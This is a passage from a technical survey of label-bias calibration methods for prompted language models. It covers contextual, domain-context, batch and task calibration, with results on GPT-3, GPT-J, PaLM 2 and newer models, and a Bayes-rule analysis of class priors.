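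Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, tested six models and found that mutual-information scoring raised accuracy when the prompt did not list the possible answers. It generally lowered accuracy for models that do better with the list. The researchers expected the method to become less useful as instruction-tuned models spread. They also note that an answer that is correct for many questions has a high probability after the domain premise, so dividing by that probability penalizes the answer for being common.

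Researchers still use the method selectively. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, reserves it for datasets where there is a strong empirical or theoretical reason to use it, and rejects it for yes-or-no questions on the grounds that a capable model should be able to produce "yes" and "no" without help. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to three datasets of multiple-choice questions about school science and common sense. Researchers now use contextual calibration mainly as a baseline for newer corrections, for example in *RBCorr* (2026).

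### The argument as four premises

Zhao and colleagues present their method as a practical fix and don't give a formal argument for it. The conclusion that it removes label bias requires four premises.

1. **An empty input reveals the bias that acts on real inputs.** Whatever pushes the model towards "Positive" on "N/A" pushes it just as hard on a real review.
2. **An unbiased model would split evenly on an empty input.** Zhao and colleagues state this for their example: ideally, GPT-3 would give "N/A" 50% for each label.
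3. **The bias is the same for every input.** One measurement per prompt is then enough. This corresponds to their finding that the three biases typically add up to a simple shift.
4. **Higher and steadier accuracy shows that the bias is gone.** Their experiments measure accuracy and its spread before and after calibration.

A little algebra shows how the premises fit together. Let *u*(*x*) be the log-odds that an unbiased model would report for input *x*, and *b*(*x*) the bias that the actual model adds. Calibration subtracts the log-odds for the dummy from the log-odds for the input:

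calibrated log-odds = u(x) + b(x) − u(N/A) − b(N/A)

If an unbiased model would split evenly on "N/A", then *u*(N/A) is zero. If the bias is the same for "N/A" as for every real input, then *b*(*x*) and *b*(N/A) cancel. Only *u*(*x*), the unbiased answer, remains.

If an unbiased model should lean towards one label on an empty input, or if "N/A" shows a different bias from the one that acts on real reviews, the correction is wrong by the same amount for every input and puts the threshold in the wrong place. A bias that varies from one input to the next is worse, because no single threshold removes it. Such a bias may even make the model rank some negative reviews above some positive ones, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking.

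Later researchers have challenged each premise. According to *Batch Calibration* (2023), "N/A" can be evidence for a label in tasks that compare two texts. Fei and colleagues replaced it with random words from the task's texts. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the method assumes the even split. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) derives a correction with one part fixed for the prompt and another that depends on the input.

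The fourth premise, unlike the others, concerns evidence. Nobody can observe *u*(*x*), so the first three premises can't be checked by comparing calibrated scores with unbiased ones. Zhao and colleagues could have counted how often the calibrated model chose each label, as they did for the uncalibrated one, but they report only its accuracy.

### The accuracy results

The experiments covered eleven tasks. Six were classification tasks: sentiment (SST-2), news topics (AGNews), encyclopedia topics (DBPedia), question types (TREC), and textual entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another (CB and RTE). In the other five, the model had to write an answer. One of these tested fact retrieval (LAMA), and four required the model to copy a detail, such as an airline or a film director, from a sentence.

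Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3 with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters and GPT-2 with 1.5 billion. They used 0, 1, 4 or 8 demonstrations and stopped there because longer prompts would have cost too much through OpenAI's interface. For each number above zero, they drew five random sets of demonstrations, in arbitrary order and without balancing the labels, and ran the model on the same sets with and without calibration. The commands in *few shot learning*, the code that Zhao and Wallace released, use 300 test examples per task, so one percentage point is about three answers.

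The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the largest GPT-3, before and after calibration.

| Task (number of labels) | No demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (4) | 43.9 → 73.9 | 62.1 → 77.1 | 61.0 → 85.9 | 79.1 → 84.3 |
| DBPedia (14) | 22.0 → 59.7 | 79.3 → 85.3 | 84.6 → 86.9 | 82.3 → 86.9 |
| TREC (6) | 47.4 → 57.4 | 57.7 → 75.7 | 60.2 → 69.7 | 45.6 → 66.9 |
| SST-2 (2) | 71.6 → 75.8 | 93.3 → 94.7 | 93.6 → 94.3 | 95.6 → 95.3 |
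| CB (3) | 30.4 → 48.2 | 50.9 → 51.8 | 45.2 → 60.7 | 59.6 → 65.0 |
| RTE (2) | 57.8 → 57.8 | 62.9 → 62.8 | 58.7 → 60.4 | 66.2 → 65.5 |
| LAMA (written answer) | 23.5 → 30.1 | 48.9 → 49.0 | 62.0 → 61.8 | 63.8 → 63.6 |

The gains are large for classifying topics and question types. The abstract of *Calibrate Before Use* gives the largest as 30.0 points, which matches the gain on AGNews without demonstrations, but two of the paper's GPT-3 results on DBPedia are larger. Accuracy there rose by 37.7 points for the largest model without demonstrations and by 35.7 points for the smallest model with one demonstration.

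Calibration raised the largest model's average score on the six classification tasks by about 17 points without demonstrations and 6 with eight. It raised the smallest model's average by 9 points without demonstrations and about 14 with one, four or eight. Unlike the small model, the large one seems to have learned some of what calibration supplied when it was given more demonstrations.

Calibration helped little or not at all on other tasks. The largest model never improved by more than two points on RTE. It gained nothing on fact retrieval with four or eight demonstrations, although the smallest model gained 1.6 points with four. Calibration sometimes lowered accuracy. Without demonstrations, GPT-2 fell from 64.3% to 58.3% on DBPedia and from 44.6% to 17.9% on CB, about half of what random guessing among three labels would score.

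Some of the improvements look smaller when compared with the accuracy of always giving the most common label. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that this baseline scores 51.8% on CB and 52.7% on RTE. Calibration raises the largest GPT-3's accuracy on CB from 30.4% to 48.2%, which is still slightly below the baseline.

Holtzman and colleagues measured 75.4% for the same model on AGNews, with no demonstrations and no calibration. This is 1.5 points above the calibrated result of Zhao and colleagues and 31.5 above their uncalibrated one. The gap between the uncalibrated results most likely comes from the wording of the prompts, since each group wrote its own. If so, calibration compensated for a prompt that suited the model badly, which is useful to someone who can't tell good prompts from bad ones. But the 30-point gain would not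 measure how much label bias GPT-3 has on news topics in general.

### Whether accuracy became steadier

Zhao and colleagues report that calibration considerably reduced the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations in most cases and never raised it by much. In their best examples, which used four demonstrations, the largest GPT-3's standard deviation fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points on AGNews and from 19.4 to 6.7 on CB.

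The benefit depended on the size of the model. Across the six classification tasks, each tested with one, four and eight demonstrations, the standard deviation fell in 16 of 18 comparisons for the largest GPT-3 but in only 8 of 18 for the smallest. Each standard deviation was estimated from only five sets of demonstrations, so single comparisons mean little, but the difference between the two models is hard to explain by chance.

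Accuracy can vary more after calibration even when the model has improved, because a model that gives nearly every input the same label has steady accuracy. With eight demonstrations on SST-2, calibration raised the smallest GPT-3 model's mean accuracy from 54.0% to 82.0%, while the standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5 percentage points.

With the demonstrations fixed, calibration also reduced the variation in accuracy across the 15 sentiment prompt formats and raised the average and the worst accuracy. For three kinds of fact, such as places of birth, it raised both across 15 prompt wordings.

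Zhao and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy between zero demonstrations and one to majority label bias, so removing that drop could link calibration's gains to this bias. They write that calibration removed it in three of four cases (TREC, AGNews, DBPedia and SST-2), but their published figures for GPT-3 don't match this. Accuracy on SST-2 rose with the first demonstration. Without calibration, accuracy dropped on five tasks, all with the smallest model: AGNews, TREC, DBPedia, CB and the extraction of film directors. Calibration removed the drop on DBPedia and film directors. Accuracy still fell, though by less, on AGNews (from 63.2% to 59.6%) and TREC (from 38.8% to 36.8%), and on CB the drop grew from 10.8 to 17.0 points. These results are weak evidence that calibration removes majority label bias.

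### The best possible correction and the choice of dummy

Two further experiments test the reference distribution. In the first, Zhao and colleagues used the validation set's labels to find the diagonal matrix W that gave the highest accuracy. This "oracle" is an upper limit for any method that multiplies each label's probability by a fixed factor. On AGNews with the largest GPT-3, contextual calibration came, in their words, surprisingly close to the oracle without using any labels.

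This is the paper's best evidence that a dummy input can locate a good threshold, but it covers only one model and one dataset, AGNews. That dataset also favours the method, since Zhao and colleagues chose the combination of "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string because it worked best there, then reused it everywhere else. Since the oracle maximises accuracy, coming close to it shows that the correction is nearly as accurate as a fixed one can be. It doesn't show whether the correction cancels a bias or finds a convenient threshold, because the oracle could be doing either.

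The second experiment compared nine choices of dummy input on SST-2 with one demonstration and on AGNews with no demonstrations. The table ranks them by AGNews accuracy.

| Dummy input | AGNews accuracy | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of "N/A", "[MASK]" and empty string | 66.5% | 79.0% |
| "nfjkhdvy84tr9bpuirvwe" | 65.5% | 78.4% |
| Empty string | 64.7% | 72.9% |
| "N/A" | 64.5% | 74.2% |
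| "dasjhasjkdhjskdhds" | 64.5% | 79.3% |
| "[MASK]" | 63.8% | 74.5% |
| "the man." | 62.0% | 79.4% |
| "the" | 59.0% | 69.1% |
| "abc" | 57.3% | 77.5% |
| No calibration | 48.5% | 66.5% |

Every dummy input improved accuracy over no calibration, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that the choice of dummy matters but that many good ones exist. This result supports using calibration to raise accuracy, but it gives less support to the claim that an empty input reveals the bias. If each of these texts carried no evidence and the bias were the same for every input, they would all give the same reference distribution and the same accuracy. Instead, accuracy on SST-2 ranges from 69.1% to 79.4%, a gain of 2.6 to 12.9 points over no calibration. The ranking also depends on the task, since "abc" is among the better dummies for sentiment but the worst for news.

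The success of the average also suggests that no single dummy input measures the bias exactly. On SST-2, the average beat each of its three components by at least 4.5 points. With two labels, the averaged threshold always lies between the lowest and the highest of the three, so it can beat all of them only if, for at least some prompts, one dummy puts the threshold too low and another too high. Averaging then cancels part of the error, which is a practical reason to use several dummies.

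### What Zhao and colleagues claimed, and the variance that remained

The paper's claims are more modest than the four premises. Zhao and colleagues say that calibration counteracts and mitigates biases, but never that it eliminates them. They state that prompts still need careful design, though calibration makes the best, average and worst prompts more similar in accuracy. They accept that fine-tuning (further training on task examples) can be more accurate in some cases, and they leave calibration of open-ended text to future work. They therefore don't assert the premise that better accuracy shows the bias is gone, though a reader might infer it from their results.

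Lu and colleagues tested how much instability was left after calibration. They had found that most prompts with poor accuracy led the model to predict one label far more often than the other, which agrees with the diagnosis in *Calibrate Before Use*. Calibration was the obvious remedy, so they applied it to GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, using prompts with two demonstrations in all possible orders. Accuracy rose a great deal, but still varied widely across the prompts.

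They show this only in a plot, without numbers, and they tested only one fairly small model. Still, the result fits what Zhao and colleagues measured for the same model on SST-2. With four demonstrations, calibration raised GPT-2's average accuracy from 64.9% to 73.8%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 8.4 to 10.9 points. Calibration clearly reduces variance for the largest GPT-3 but does not do so reliably for small models, so the two papers conflict less than their summaries suggest.

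Variance can survive the correction in two ways. The dummy may put the threshold in the wrong place for some prompts, as the comparison of dummies suggests, or some orders of the demonstrations may leave the model worse at telling the classes apart. Calibration can't fix the second problem. With two labels, it never changes how the model ranks the inputs, so a prompt's calibrated accuracy can't exceed the accuracy at its best threshold. The plot from Lu and colleagues doesn't separate these causes. Finding the best threshold for every order, as Zhao and colleagues did for a single sentiment prompt, could separate them.

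Lu and colleagues responded by choosing among orders instead of correcting the output. They had the model write its own unlabelled test texts, counted how often each order led to each label, and kept the four orders with the most even counts. On SST-2 with four demonstrations, this raised GPT-2's average from 66.8% to 81.8% and cut the standard deviation from 10.8 to 3.9 points. The four orders that did best on labelled data averaged 86.1%. Much like contextual calibration, their method treats an even split between labels as a sign of a good prompt, but it uses realistic texts and can discard an order that changing the threshold would not fix.

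They also found that adding demonstrations did not reliably reduce the variance, and concluded that sensitivity to order was probably fundamental to few-shot prompting. That conclusion now looks too pessimistic for classification. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compares five random orders of the same demonstrations and confirms earlier findings that accuracy on classification tasks varies little with order when the prompt contains many demonstrations. On reasoning tasks, the variance grew as demonstrations were added. The variance that remains after calibration is therefore mainly a problem for short classification prompts, which people write when they have few labelled examples.

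## Is an empty input neutral?

The first premise is that an empty input reveals the bias acting on real ones. This was already open to doubt in 2021, because accuracy on film reviews varied by ten points with the choice of dummy input. Fei and colleagues investigated why, mostly with GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. They found that "N/A" has a meaning of its own, differs in length from most real inputs, and contains none of the words typical of the task.

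### What is wrong with "N/A"

To test the token itself, Fei and colleagues averaged GPT-J's label probabilities over three datasets of film and product reviews. Calibrating with "N/A" made the model slightly more inclined to answer "positive" than before, and calibrating with a longer string of "N/A"s increased this tilt. The same number of random English words did not cause it. Because the method divides by the dummy's probabilities, it can only push answers towards "positive" if the dummy itself leaned towards "negative". GPT-J therefore seems to treat "N/A" as mildly bad news, perhaps because people are rarely pleased when something is not available. (In the 2021 example GPT-3 leaned towards "Positive" on "N/A", but that figure mixes the meaning of the token with the effect of the prompt, and a single dummy can't separate the two.)

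The length of the dummy input also matters. When the researchers tested the longest and shortest tenth of the texts in each of 24 datasets, calibration worked better on long texts with long random dummies and on short texts with short ones. They conclude that a dummy gives a better estimate of the prompt's effect when its length matches the text's. A likely reason is that a long input puts more text between the demonstrations and the answer, which changes how much the demonstrations' labels influence the answer.

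The biggest problem is that a dataset's vocabulary can itself bias the model toward a label. The TweetEval-hate dataset contains tweets labelled "hate" or "neutral". When Fei and colleagues filled the input with random words from these tweets, GPT-J gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although random words express no hatred. Random English words produced no preference for either label. On film reviews, random words from the dataset didn't have this effect. Contextual calibration can't correct for a bias that its dummy input doesn't trigger, and after calibration with "N/A", GPT-J still labelled most of the tweets as hateful.

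### Three sources of label bias

Fei and colleagues call this pull domain-label bias. Their example is a model that classifies patients as "sick" or "healthy" from medical descriptions. Such descriptions are mostly about people with health problems, so the model associates their ordinary vocabulary with "sick" and leans toward that label regardless of the particular patient's condition.

This completes a typology with three parts, one for each ingredient of the probability P(*y* | *x*, *C*):

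- **Vanilla-label bias** comes from the label name *y*. The model prefers one name to another without any context, as in common token bias.
- **Context-label bias** comes from the context *C*, meaning the demonstrations, their order and the format. Majority label bias and recency bias belong here.
- **Domain-label bias** comes from the texts *x*, or more exactly from the words that the task's texts have in common.

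A dummy input such as "N/A" uses the same prompt and label names as a real input, so it can in principle reveal vanilla-label and context-label bias, but not domain-label bias. The three biases are not fully independent, because the words in hateful tweets can only bias the model towards "hate" if "hate" is one of the label names.

To measure domain-label bias, one runs the model on random English words and on random words from the task, with as many words as an average text in the dataset, and compares the label probabilities:

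domain-label bias = ½ × the sum over all labels *y* of | P(*y* | English words) − P(*y* | task words) |

The score lies between zero and one. If random English words had led GPT-J to give the hate dataset's two labels equal probability, its score there would be ½ × (0.45 + 0.45), or 0.45. Scores were highest for detecting hate speech, irony or someone's stance, and lowest for textual entailment. Film reviews scored low, but financial statements and lines of poetry, which are rarer kinds of text, scored much higher. The datasets with the most bias were largely the same across five models, from a GPT-3 with 350 million weights to the one with 175 billion.

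The measure is useful for choosing datasets, but not for checking whether a correction has worked. Reif and Schwartz point out that Fei and colleagues also calibrate with random words, so the same outputs would be used both to make the correction and to test it. Also, with two labels, calibration subtracts the same amount from the log-odds for English words and for task words, so the gap between them stays the same.

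### Domain-context calibration

The remedy in Fei and colleagues is to build the dummy from the task's own words. Domain-context calibration works as follows.

1. Pool the words of the task's unlabelled texts and work out the average length of a text.
2. Draw that many words at random to make a dummy text. It has the vocabulary of the task but makes no grammatical sense, and it will usually mix words from all the classes.
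3. Run the model on 20 such texts and average the label probabilities to get the reference distribution.
4. Correct the real inputs with it as in contextual calibration.

With a reference distribution of 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for the other label, for example, the model would answer "hate" only when it gave "hate" a probability above 95%. This is the same as subtracting 2.94 from every tweet's log-odds of "hate". The method needs 20 extra runs per prompt instead of three, plus a supply of unlabelled texts. About 50 texts were enough in the researchers' tests, although their main experiments used the whole test set.

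They tested the method on 24 datasets with GPT-J, using five random sets of eight demonstrations. The table gives the average macro-F1 score for each type of task, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Type of task (datasets) | No calibration | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and topic (10) | 64.0 | 67.5 | 72.2 |
| Textual entailment (4) | 31.8 | 35.2 | 43.0 |
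| Detection of hate speech, irony and stance (10) | 40.6 | 38.8 | 52.4 |
| All (24) | 48.9 | 50.1 | 59.1 |

Domain-context calibration raised the score on 23 datasets and left one unchanged, whereas contextual calibration lowered it on 12. The paper's headline 20% improvement for GPT-J is relative and amounts to about ten points. The researchers also ran 12 of the datasets on the largest GPT-3, where the average score was 56.7 without calibration, 58.6 with contextual calibration and 64.3 with domain-context calibration. Nearly all of the gap between the two calibration methods on GPT-3 came from the detection tasks and financial news.

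The metric makes some of these gains look better than they are. GPT-J went from 32.8 to 61.2 on the hate dataset, whose two classes are nearly balanced. A constant answer would score about 33 there and a coin toss about 50, so a model could gain about 17 of those 28 points by spreading its answers across both classes without reading the tweets. The other 11 do require telling tweets apart. On the entailment dataset RTE, the score rose from 43.1 to 50.3, which is no better than a coin toss, so the method made GPT-J's answers more even without revealing any ability to do the task.

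The two methods differ most when the prompt has no demonstrations. On three tweet datasets, for hate, irony and offensive language, GPT-J averaged 56.0 without calibration, 30.9 with contextual calibration and 65.9 with domain-context calibration. Giving nearly every tweet the same label would score about 30.9, so calibrating with "N/A" seems to have turned a moderate bias into a strong one. With eight demonstrations the three scores were 50.8, 48.4 and 64.2, so contextual calibration did much less harm but still trailed domain-context calibration. OpenAI's instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 followed a similar pattern with eight demonstrations, scoring 58.5, 57.3 and 71.9. Adding a written description of the task raised its uncalibrated score to 64.1 but lowered its score with domain-context calibration to 68.1, which suggests that the description and the calibration have partly overlapping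 effects.

Fei and colleagues also changed one feature of the dummy input at a time. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved GPT-J's average, using more random words improved it again, and switching to words from the task improved it much further. This supports all three complaints about "N/A". The entailment results show that vocabulary does not explain all of the improvement, because these tasks had the least domain-label bias and domain-context calibration still beat contextual calibration on them by eight points.

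Another approach uses many varied dummy inputs that contain no task words. He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to write meaningless symbols, words, phrases and sentences, such as "A message without purpose." They preferred texts that the words around the answer could naturally follow, which ruled out strings like "123abc". They also distinguish an empty text from a neutral one, since a lukewarm review does express an attitude. They then adjusted about 0.1% of the weights of RoBERTa, a small model that fills in masked words, until these texts produced more even label probabilities, rather than correcting the model's output. Accuracy without demonstrations rose after the first one or few batches and then began to fall. The researchers had expected this, because a model trained too long on such texts may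 end up giving even probabilities whatever the input. However varied they are, empty texts of this kind can't reveal label bias that comes from the task's vocabulary.

### Are word associations bias or evidence?

One can object that domain-label bias isn't a bias, and that domain-context calibration therefore throws away evidence. A tweet full of insults is more likely to be hateful than a tweet about the weather, so a model should raise the probability of "hate" when the input contains insults. Reif and Schwartz define label bias as a preference that holds regardless of the input, but domain-label bias depends on the words in the input.

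Words that distinguish hateful tweets from tweets in general may not distinguish the hateful tweets within a given dataset from the rest. Fei and colleagues note that people who test hate-speech detectors often deliberately include tweets that look hateful but aren't. If nearly every tweet in the dataset contains alarming words, those words are little help in identifying the hateful ones, but they still push the model towards the same label for every tweet.

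The researchers tested the role of the label names by running GPT-J on the hate dataset with three pairs: "neutral" and "hate", "favor" and "against", and the meaningless "X" and "Y". With either of the last two pairs, calibrating with random English words gave about the same result as calibrating with random words from the tweets. The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so the pull towards "hate" depends on the model's associations with that word.

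Without calibration, and also with contextual calibration, GPT-J did better with the less relevant names. A cautious user might conclude that meaningless labels are the way to avoid domain-label bias. But the best result of all came from "neutral" and "hate" with domain-context calibration. Subtracting a constant can't improve how a model ranks the tweets, so the associations of the word "hate" were probably helping GPT-J to tell them apart all along, while a badly placed threshold hid the benefit. ("X" and "Y" also did better than "favor" and "against" after calibration, so a label name that seems sensible to a person can be worse than none.)

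The objection is therefore partly right. Word associations are evidence, and the method keeps the part of that evidence that differs from tweet to tweet, discarding only the part that the tweets share. Whether the shared part is an error depends on how common hate is in the collection. About half of these tweets are hateful, so a starting point of 0.95 is far too high, but it would be about right if 95% were. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and it would be more convincing if the researchers had repeated it on a task such as financial sentiment.

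### Tasks with two texts

An entailment prompt has two inputs, and contextual calibration replaces both with "N/A". *Batch Calibration*, a paper from Google and the University of Cambridge, objects that a model may predict entailment because the two inputs match. It reports this effect on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and argues that it also occurs in paraphrase recognition. An unbiased model might do the same, since any text entails and paraphrases itself. In that case the "N/A" prompt isn't neutral, and the correction subtracts a sensible judgement as if it were a bias.

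Random words don't solve the problem. A prompt that begins "Question: that What old rubisco's the did Which?" no longer contains two identical texts, but the team suspects the model finds accidental connections between such strings and the demonstrations.

They tested both methods on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, using 13 tasks and one demonstration per class. Twelve of the tasks involve two or more texts. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the small and large versions of the model, averaged over five sets of demonstrations.

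| Model and test | No calibration | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, QNLI | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 |
| PaLM 2-L, QNLI | 64.7 | 69.7 | 69.0 |
| PaLM 2-S, average of 13 tasks | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| PaLM 2-L, average of 13 tasks | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 |

Contextual calibration lowered the small model's accuracy on all seven entailment tasks, with a severe drop on QNLI, but raised the large model's accuracy on six of the seven. The pattern reversed on the two paraphrase tasks, where accuracy rose for the small model and fell slightly for the large one, even though an empty paraphrase prompt also compares "N/A" with itself. Whether a task has two input texts therefore does not reliably predict whether the method will fail.

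The proposed explanation also has a gap. If the model favours "entailment" on the dummy input, dividing by the dummy's probabilities should push answers on real inputs away from "entailment". But the team describes PaLM 2's calibrated answers on QNLI as leaning towards it. Either the model favoured "entailment" less on the dummy than on real inputs, or something else went wrong. The 24-point loss is real, but its cause is less certain than the matching-texts explanation suggests.

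A simpler account fits more of the results. Calibration replaces the model's original bias with the error introduced by the dummy input, so it helps when that error is smaller than the bias. Without calibration, PaLM 2-L did much worse on QNLI than the smaller PaLM 2-S, which is odd for a stronger model and suggests that PaLM 2-L's threshold was badly off. Even a flawed dummy input could then improve its results. PaLM 2-S was already doing well, so calibration was more likely to make it worse.

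Domain-context calibration beat contextual calibration almost everywhere in Fei and colleagues' tests, but it averaged about a point lower in the other study with PaLM 2-L. The type of input helps explain the difference, because jumbled words seem to be a better stand-in for one text than for a pair, and 20 of Fei and colleagues' 24 datasets have a single text as input.

### Using one of the two texts as the dummy

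Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Task Calibration*, give up on empty inputs for such tasks. Instead they run the model on each text without the other. In the language of entailment, the premise is the text that one takes as given and the hypothesis is the text that may or may not follow from it. Their score for a label *y* is

score(y) = P(y | both) × ln( P(y | both)² / ( P(y | premise only) × P(y | hypothesis only) ) )

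A label scores high if it is probable given both texts and more probable than it is given either text alone. Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.60 for the pair, 0.70 for the premise alone and 0.80 for the hypothesis alone. The score for "entailment" is 0.60 × ln(0.36 / 0.56), or −0.27. For "not entailment", it is 0.40 × ln(0.16 / 0.06), or 0.39. The answer changes to "not entailment" because the model gives "entailment" a lower probability for the pair than for either text alone. Since the single-text probabilities differ from pair to pair, the method can change how the model ranks the inputs, which no fixed threshold can do. It needs two extra model runs for every input.

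The motive was what Li and colleagues call preference bias, a model's tendency to answer from one text and ignore the other. They reasoned that when one text is missing, the right answer is "not entailment", and found that Mistral-7B often gave a different one. On SciTail, a dataset of science questions, more than 90% of its errors matched the answer it gave from the hypothesis alone. This is weaker evidence of preference bias than it looks, because a model with a general bias towards "entailment" would give that answer both to the pair and to the hypothesis alone. Its errors would then match even if it did not rely especially on the hypothesis.

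Task calibration nevertheless did well when Li and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, on 13 datasets without demonstrations. It improved on the uncalibrated model in all 39 comparisons, whereas contextual calibration did so in 26. The QNLI failure did not recur, as contextual calibration raised Mistral's accuracy from 74.8% to 75.8% and lowered Phi-3's only from 72.7% to 71.4%. But on CB, an entailment dataset with three labels, contextual calibration lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 39.3% to 10.7%, or six correct answers out of 56, while task calibration raised it to 83.9%. A score of 10.7% is far below chance, which suggests that contextual calibration pushed the model toward a label that is rare in the test set.

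As with PaLM 2, the effect of contextual calibration depended heavily on the model. It helped Mistral on 11 of the 13 datasets and Llama-2 on 12, but it lowered Phi-3's score on nine.

A single text from the pair is not a neutral input either, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it is. They assume that it biases the model in the same way as the full pair. This fails when the model gives the right answer for each text alone but the wrong one for both together. In one of their examples, Phi-3 correctly answered "false" when it saw only the question or only the sentence, but wrongly answered "true" when it saw both. The formula favors the answer that becomes more likely when the texts are combined, so it kept the wrong one. Li and colleagues put such cases at about 5% of the original errors on QNLI and report that the method corrected 61% of all the original errors. However, Phi-3's accuracy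 rose by only 5.8 points. If these figures come from the same run, the method must also have changed about 11% of all answers from right to wrong.

### Evidence from newer models

Reif and Schwartz ran the broadest test of both dummy inputs, using ten models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon families on 279 tasks. Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all and could reduce it, especially in instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration gave substantial gains with few or no demonstrations, but it mostly failed to help instruction-tuned models given eight or more demonstrations. This agrees with what Fei and colleagues found about vocabulary, though demonstrations and instruction tuning reduce the benefit of the correction.

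Domain-label bias persists in some models but has nearly vanished in others. Li and colleagues ran additional tests on two hate-speech datasets and one offensive-language dataset. Contextual calibration did not improve Phi-3's scores, while domain-context calibration raised them by 8 to 18 points. Domain-context calibration raised Mistral-7B's scores by only 1 to 3 points. Both models are instruction-tuned and were tested without demonstrations, so the type of model does not predict the size of the bias.

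*RBCorr* reports that contextual calibration raised the entailment accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1-8B from 49.0% to 60.7% on one standard dataset and from 49.2% to 57.9% on another. The instruction-tuned version gained 1.2 and 4.4 points. With the same dummy inputs, the base model lost between 9.5 and 14 points on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In an empty question, the letters A to D don't stand for any answers, so the model's preference among them may have little to do with its preference in a real question.

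Calibrating with a dummy input can also introduce bias into a prompt that had little before. *TriCalRAG* tests models on finding faults in computer logs. Of the eight set-ups that showed the model similar past incidents, none was badly one-sided before contextual calibration, but two were afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that a better dummy input wouldn't help much in the most recent models. When Guo and Yuan replaced "N/A" and the other dummy inputs with random words from the task, the correction fixed 16 of 45 lopsided cases, the same number as with the original inputs. But most of their label names, such as "circle" and "square", have nothing to do with the texts, so there was probably little domain-label bias for the random words to pick up.

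## Should an unbiased model split evenly?

Even if a dummy input carried no evidence, contextual calibration would still depend on its second premise, that an unbiased model would give every label the same probability for such an input. Without evidence, the best estimate of a class's probability is its share of the cases. If 2% of a clinic's patients have a disease, a well-informed model that receives a blank record should give "sick" a probability of 2%.

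In log-odds, 2% is ln(0.02 / 0.98), or −3.89. Contextual calibration would treat this as a bias and add 3.89 to every patient's score, although nothing was wrong with the model. The premise that an unbiased model should split evenly does hold for the film reviews in SST-2, because half of them are positive.

### Calibration and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule separates what a text shows from what one assumed before reading it:

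P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. The prior P(*y*) is the assumed share of class *y* among all inputs. The likelihood P(*x* | *y*) is the probability of text *x* among texts of class *y*.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) applies the rule to few-shot prompting. A prompted model behaves as if the labels had certain shares, *p*(*y*), which may differ from the real shares, *q*(*y*). If the model's likelihoods are right, the correct probabilities are

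q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × q(y) / p(y)

Dividing by *p*(*y*) removes the model's assumed label shares, and multiplying by *q*(*y*) puts in the real ones. Contextual calibration only divides, using the model's output on "N/A" in place of *p*(*y*). Leaving out *q*(*y*) has the same effect as assuming that all labels are equally common, so the method replaces the model's assumed shares with equal ones.

Suppose the clinic's model uses a prior of 30% that a patient is sick, and gives one patient a 60% probability of being sick. The prior odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43, and the odds for this patient are 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5. Dividing the second by the first gives 3.5, so the patient's record is 3.5 times as probable for a sick patient as for a healthy one. The table combines this ratio with three priors.

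| Assumed share of sick patients | Odds before reading the record | Odds after reading it | Probability of "sick" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (the model's assumption) | 0.43 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 50% (equal shares) | 1 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2% (the true share) | 0.020 | 0.071 | 6.7% |

The right answer is "healthy". The uncalibrated model gets it wrong, and calibration makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

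This reading depends on the likelihoods being right and only the shares being wrong, which statisticians call label shift. *Generative Calibration* tested it on SST-2 with prompts of four demonstrations. To estimate the shares implicit in GPT-2's predictions, the researchers had the model write 100 reviews, used it to classify each one, and averaged the probabilities. The average for "positive" was above 50% unless all four demonstrations were negative. GPT-2 typically ranked a random positive review above a random negative one more than 95% of the time, but its macro-F1 hardly reached 0.8 because its threshold was in the wrong place.

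As the paper acknowledges, good ranking doesn't prove that the likelihoods are right. Doubling every log-odds would leave the ranking unchanged but make the model far too confident. Inserting the true shares would then not give the correct threshold.

### When equal shares are the right target

Splitting predictions evenly is right when the classes are equally common. It can also be right when some classes are more common than others, if the user cares equally about each class rather than each case. Choosing the label with the highest likelihood maximizes the average per-class accuracy, however common each class is.

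Healthy patients at the clinic outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1, so equal shares give the best decisions if missing a sick patient is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor who screens for a dangerous disease might accept that ratio, but it comes from the rarity of the disease, not from anyone weighing the harms.

Suppose a classifier that assumes equal shares correctly labels 90% of the patients in each class. Among 1,000 patients, it finds 18 of the 20 sick ones and wrongly labels 98 of the 980 healthy ones as sick. Only 18 of its 116 "sick" answers are correct. Its overall accuracy is 90%, while answering "healthy" every time would be 98% accurate.

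Rare abuse on an online platform poses the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses language models to label sampled content and estimate how much breaks the rules. It shows mathematically that when violations are rare, false positives cause most of the error in the estimate. If 2% of posts were abusive, a labeller with the imaginary classifier's error rates would report 11.6%.

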